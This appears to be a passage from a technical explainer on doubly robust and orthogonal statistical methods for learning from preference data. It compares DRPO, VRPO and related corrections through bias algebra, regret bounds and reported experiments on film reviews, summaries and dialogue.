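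Xu and colleagues' printed formula uses one residual for both sides of a pair. This is equivalent to using a separate residual for each side if ĝ(y, y′) and ĝ(y′, y) always sum to 1, as they do under the Bradley–Terry model. A language-model judge that favors whichever response comes first by 5 percentage points would make the printed estimate 0.05 too high, even with exact weights. Their training code avoids this problem by including every pair in both orders.

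### Why the errors multiply

The importance-weighting identity turns the average over new responses into an average over the dataset with the exact weight w. The average label for a pair is g, so the expected error of the doubly robust estimate is

E[ w ĝ ] + E[ ŵ (g − ĝ) ] − E[ w g ] = E[ (w − ŵ)(ĝ − g) ]

Each term in the result has both errors as factors, so the average is zero if either component is exact. If both are wrong, halving both errors cuts the bias to a quarter. In the next table, the two errors from the last row of the example shrink together.

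| Size of both errors | Direct | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | −0.060 | −0.034 | −0.069 |
| Half | −0.030 | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Quarter | −0.015 | −0.009 | −0.004 |

The doubly robust estimate is therefore better once both components are reasonably good. It doesn't help when both are bad, particularly if they fail in the same place, as they do here with B and C.

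Combining the ratio with a preference model also reduces variance. With exact weights, the variance per pair is 0.188 for importance sampling and 0.054 for the doubly robust estimate with a correct preference model, so 1,000 pairs with the doubly robust estimate give about the same precision as 3,500 with importance sampling. Xu and colleagues prove that the doubly robust variance is the lowest possible in large samples unless one assumes a particular form for the preferences. Most of the reduction doesn't require a good preference model, since one that always predicts 50% already lowers the variance to 0.064.

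### Neyman orthogonality and sample splitting

Statisticians call a quantity a nuisance if they estimate it only because they need it to estimate something else. Here the nuisances are the data policy and the preference model. An estimate is Neyman-orthogonal if small errors in the nuisances, around their true values, have no first-order effect on the estimate. The doubly robust estimate meets this condition because its bias is a product of the errors in the two nuisances. Importance sampling alone doesn't, because its bias grows in proportion to the error in the weights.

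In 2018, Chernozhukov and colleagues built a general method on this condition, double machine learning, which uses flexible models for the nuisances while keeping the final estimate reliable. *Orthogonal Statistical Learning* (Foster and Syrgkanis, 2019) extends it from estimating a number to learning a function or a policy. The condition then requires the derivative of the loss gradient with respect to the nuisances to be zero at the truth. For a parametric target, it is enough for the nuisance errors to shrink like n^(−1/4). With 10,000 examples, that allows errors of about 0.1. The product of two such errors is 0.01, about the size of ordinary sampling noise.

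Training passes through many policies on the way to the best one, so it helps if the condition holds for all of them. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) calls this universal orthogonality. The total-preference estimate has this property because the derivation above works for any π. *Stochastic Gradients under Nuisances* (2025) analyses training with noisy gradients. The bias term in its bounds contains the fourth power of the nuisance error if the loss is orthogonal (0.0001 for an error of 0.1) and the square if it isn't (0.01 for the same error).

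These results require the nuisance estimates to be independent of the data used for the correction. If a large preference model has memorized every label in the dataset, its residuals are all zero, so the correction is also zero. This leaves the direct estimate, with whatever errors the model makes on new responses.

Sample splitting prevents this by fitting the nuisances on one part of the data and computing residuals on the rest, but it reduces precision. As *Outcome-adapted Automatic Debiased Machine Learning* (2026) notes, the variance then depends on the size of the held-out part, so an even split doubles it. Cross-fitting recovers the lost precision. *Identification and Debiased Learning of Causal Effects with General Instrumental Variables* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which divides the data into K equal folds and, for each fold, fits the nuisances on all the others. Every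 example then contributes a residual from a model that was not fitted on it. For preference data, two folds would mean training two preference models and two stand-ins for the data policy.

### Reward errors, ratio errors and the regret bound

Doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO), the training method of Xu and colleagues, maximizes the estimated total preference minus β times the KL divergence from μ̂. Leaving out constants, they bound its regret, the gap in total preference to the best policy in the class, by

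β + √(v/n) + v/n + ‖μ̂/μ − 1‖ · ‖ĝ − g‖

where v measures the complexity of the policy class. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the same kind of bound applies to the lost reward, with the reward error ‖r̂ − r‖ in place of ‖ĝ − g‖. The bound for PPO contains ‖r̂ − r‖ on its own. The DPO bound given earlier contains the reference error on its own instead.

Suppose the reward error is 0.2 and the ratio error is 0.1. Before constants are included, the error term is 0.2 for PPO and 0.02, the product of the two errors, for DRPO. In the appendix, DRPO's product is multiplied by M, the largest allowed density ratio, while PPO's reward error is multiplied only by √M. With these constants, DRPO's term is smaller only if the ratio error is below 1/√M. That threshold is 0.63 in the running example, where M is 2.5, but 0.01 if some responses have a ratio of 10,000.

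Such accuracy is hard to reach on long text. If a stand-in's log-probabilities are off by ±0.03 nats per token, independently, the root-mean-square ratio error over 500 tokens is about 100%. At ±0.1 nats, the error is about 14,000%, and multiplying by it makes DRPO's bound much worse than PPO's. These are upper bounds, so DRPO could still do better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

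Double robustness also does not protect the KL penalty. For a flexible policy, an error in μ̂ changes the odds between two responses by the same factor as in DPO. In the running example, this error matters little at the β of 0.04 that Xu and colleagues used, because the preference for C over B multiplies the odds of C against B by about 120.

### Tests on film reviews, summaries and dialogue

In the clearest test of double robustness, Xu and colleagues estimated a win rate without training on it. They fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model to write film reviews from the IMDb dataset, labelled its responses with a sentiment classifier and trained a second policy with DPO. The second policy's true total preference over the first was 0.681. They then estimated this number with each combination of a right or wrong preference model and a right or wrong data policy, averaging over 500 simulations.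 The wrong preference model output random numbers between 0 and 1, and the wrong data policy was the model before fine-tuning.

When both components were wrong, the mean squared error was by far the largest and hardly fell beyond 800 pairs. It was substantially lower when either component was correct, and close to zero at 1,500 pairs when both were. This matches the theory, but random predictions are a fairly mild kind of error. They average 50% for every pair, whereas a real preference model tends to consistently overrate or underrate particular kinds of response.

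At each training step, DRPO samples two or three new responses per prompt, scores them against the dataset's responses with the preference model, and adds the weighted residuals. The compute it needs is therefore closer to PPO's than to DPO's. Xu and colleagues tried a Bradley–Terry reward model and a more general preference model as ĝ, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

On the Reddit summaries mentioned earlier, both versions clearly beat PPO and DPO. Xu and colleagues also compared the Bradley–Terry version with six other direct methods, and it won between 63.5% and 98.5% of the comparisons. The judge was instructed to prefer the shorter summary if both were clear, which may have favored DRPO. In one published example, PPO copied whole sentences from the post, while DRPO wrote a single sentence.

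On dialogue, DRPO with the general preference model did best. The Bradley–Terry version was about level with DPO and won 57% of comparisons against PPO, which used the same reward model. The shared reward model makes the PPO comparison the most informative, but the two methods also differ in objectives and optimizers. A DRPO run without the residual term would show how much the correction contributes. On AlpacaEval 2.0, DRPO's length-controlled win rate was 86.4%, close to two DPO variants designed for noisy labels (86.9% and 85.1%) and below a third, Dr. DPO (92.2%).

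Xu and colleagues say hardware limits kept them from testing substantially larger models. They did little tuning of DRPO but reported the best version of PPO, so differences in tuning probably don't exaggerate DRPO's advantage.

### What the correction cannot repair

DRPO clips the density ratio to a range around 1. Clipping adds no bias if the preference model is right, because the residuals then average zero whatever weights multiply them. If the model is wrong, clipping means the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be exact. With the model that swaps B and C, capping the exact weights at 1.5 lowers the estimate from 0.622 to 0.579. The clipped correction still removes some of the error in the direct estimate, which is 0.562.

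A better preference model can't remove the noise entirely, because individual labels remain unpredictable. If an annotator prefers B to A 73% of the time, even a perfect model leaves a residual of 0.27 or −0.73. For 500-token responses whose weights have a second moment of 145, the correction from 10,000 pairs would have a standard error of about 0.04, which is large compared with many differences between training methods. The survey of reinforcement learning for economics mentions two remedies from older work: self-normalizing the weights inside the doubly robust formula, and training the prediction model to minimize the variance of the final estimate.

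The correction also needs coverage. If the data policy never writes C, there are no residuals for C, so the estimate keeps the preference model's full error on C, multiplied by the current policy's probability of writing C. The product structure doesn't reduce this error, however accurate the other weights are. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, lists objectives that are robust to misspecification among the field's most important open problems.

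### Corrections without importance weights

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, introduces variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), which needs no ratio between the current policy and the data policy. VRPO keeps the usual loss for a reward model or DPO and adds two terms based on an auxiliary preference model, which is more flexible than the model in training. One term subtracts the expected loss under the auxiliary model on the dataset's pairs, and the other adds the expected loss under that model on new pairs sampled from the data policy. If the sampling policy is correct, the two terms cancel on average.

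For the logistic loss, the result simplifies. Let Δ be the reward gap in the model being trained and p the auxiliary model's probability that the first response wins. The VRPO loss is

E_new[ log(1 + e^Δ) − pΔ ] − E_data[ (z − p)Δ ]

The left-hand part trains on new pairs with the auxiliary model's probabilities as labels, and the right-hand part corrects those labels with residuals from the annotators. Unlike in DRPO, the residuals are unweighted, because VRPO is designed to fit the data policy's pairs more precisely, not to move the fit toward the current policy.

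If the reward model can represent the true preferences, VRPO finds the right answer when either the auxiliary model or the sampling policy is correct. If the reward model is misspecified, the sampling policy must be correct, because otherwise VRPO finds the best fit for the wrong mix of pairs. The theory predicts lower variance only when the reward model is misspecified. In the one-parameter example, VRPO with exact components reduces the variance of the unweighted t by about 14% when the true rewards are 0, 2 and 1, and by nothing when they are 0, 1 and 2.

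Ye and colleagues tested all four combinations of correct and wrong components on film reviews with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Their wrong preference model was a harsher test because it reversed every preference. The average reward, out of a maximum of 1, was about 0.95 for most sampling temperatures when both components were correct, between 0.8 and 0.95 when one was correct, and below 0.8 when neither was.

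On the HH dialogues, VRPO's answers beat DPO's in 78–81% of comparisons across five sampling temperatures. Lower variance alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gain. Ye and colleagues used a hinge loss to avoid the exploding gradients they had seen with the logistic loss. The hinge loss doesn't explain the gain, because DPO with a hinge loss did worse than ordinary DPO. The new pairs may matter more, since they give the policy additional examples with soft labels that it can't simply memorize. Training on those pairs without the residual correction would test this. When Ye and colleagues applied the same correction to a reward model and then ran PPO, the resulting policy won only 48–64% of comparisons against ordinary PPO.

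The judge may also have rewarded detail too readily. In one published example, it preferred VRPO's answer for its background information, although the answer wrongly said that "meta" is the Greek word for "metamorphosis". Gains on Reddit summaries were modest. Ye and colleagues attribute this to a sampling policy trained only on preferred summaries.

Adding weights to VRPO's residuals would suit it to a moving policy. The reward-model loss would be the auxiliary model's expected loss on new pairs from the current policy, plus the weighted difference between the actual and expected losses on the old pairs. By the same algebra, the bias of this loss would be a product of the weight error and the auxiliary model's error. This could protect the method of Ackermann and colleagues from errors in its weights, though the pair weights would still be very noisy for long responses.

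Orthogonal losses can also use data other than labels. When one response is much better, annotators nearly always choose it, so labels contain little information about the size of the gap. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) also uses the time each choice took, since people tend to decide faster when the gap is large. The method first fits a rough reward model to the labels, then uses that model as the nuisance in a Neyman-orthogonal loss. For linear reward models, the paper proves that the advantage over labels alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards.

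*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) applies prediction and correction to a different problem, bias in AI judges. Its method, debiased DPO, moves an AI judge's labels toward human preferences. In the simplest form of this approach, an AI judge labels every pair, people label a random subset, and the differences between the two sets of labels on that subset provide the correction. Because the developer chooses the subset, the chance that a pair gets a human label is known exactly, so the weights based on it contain no estimation error.
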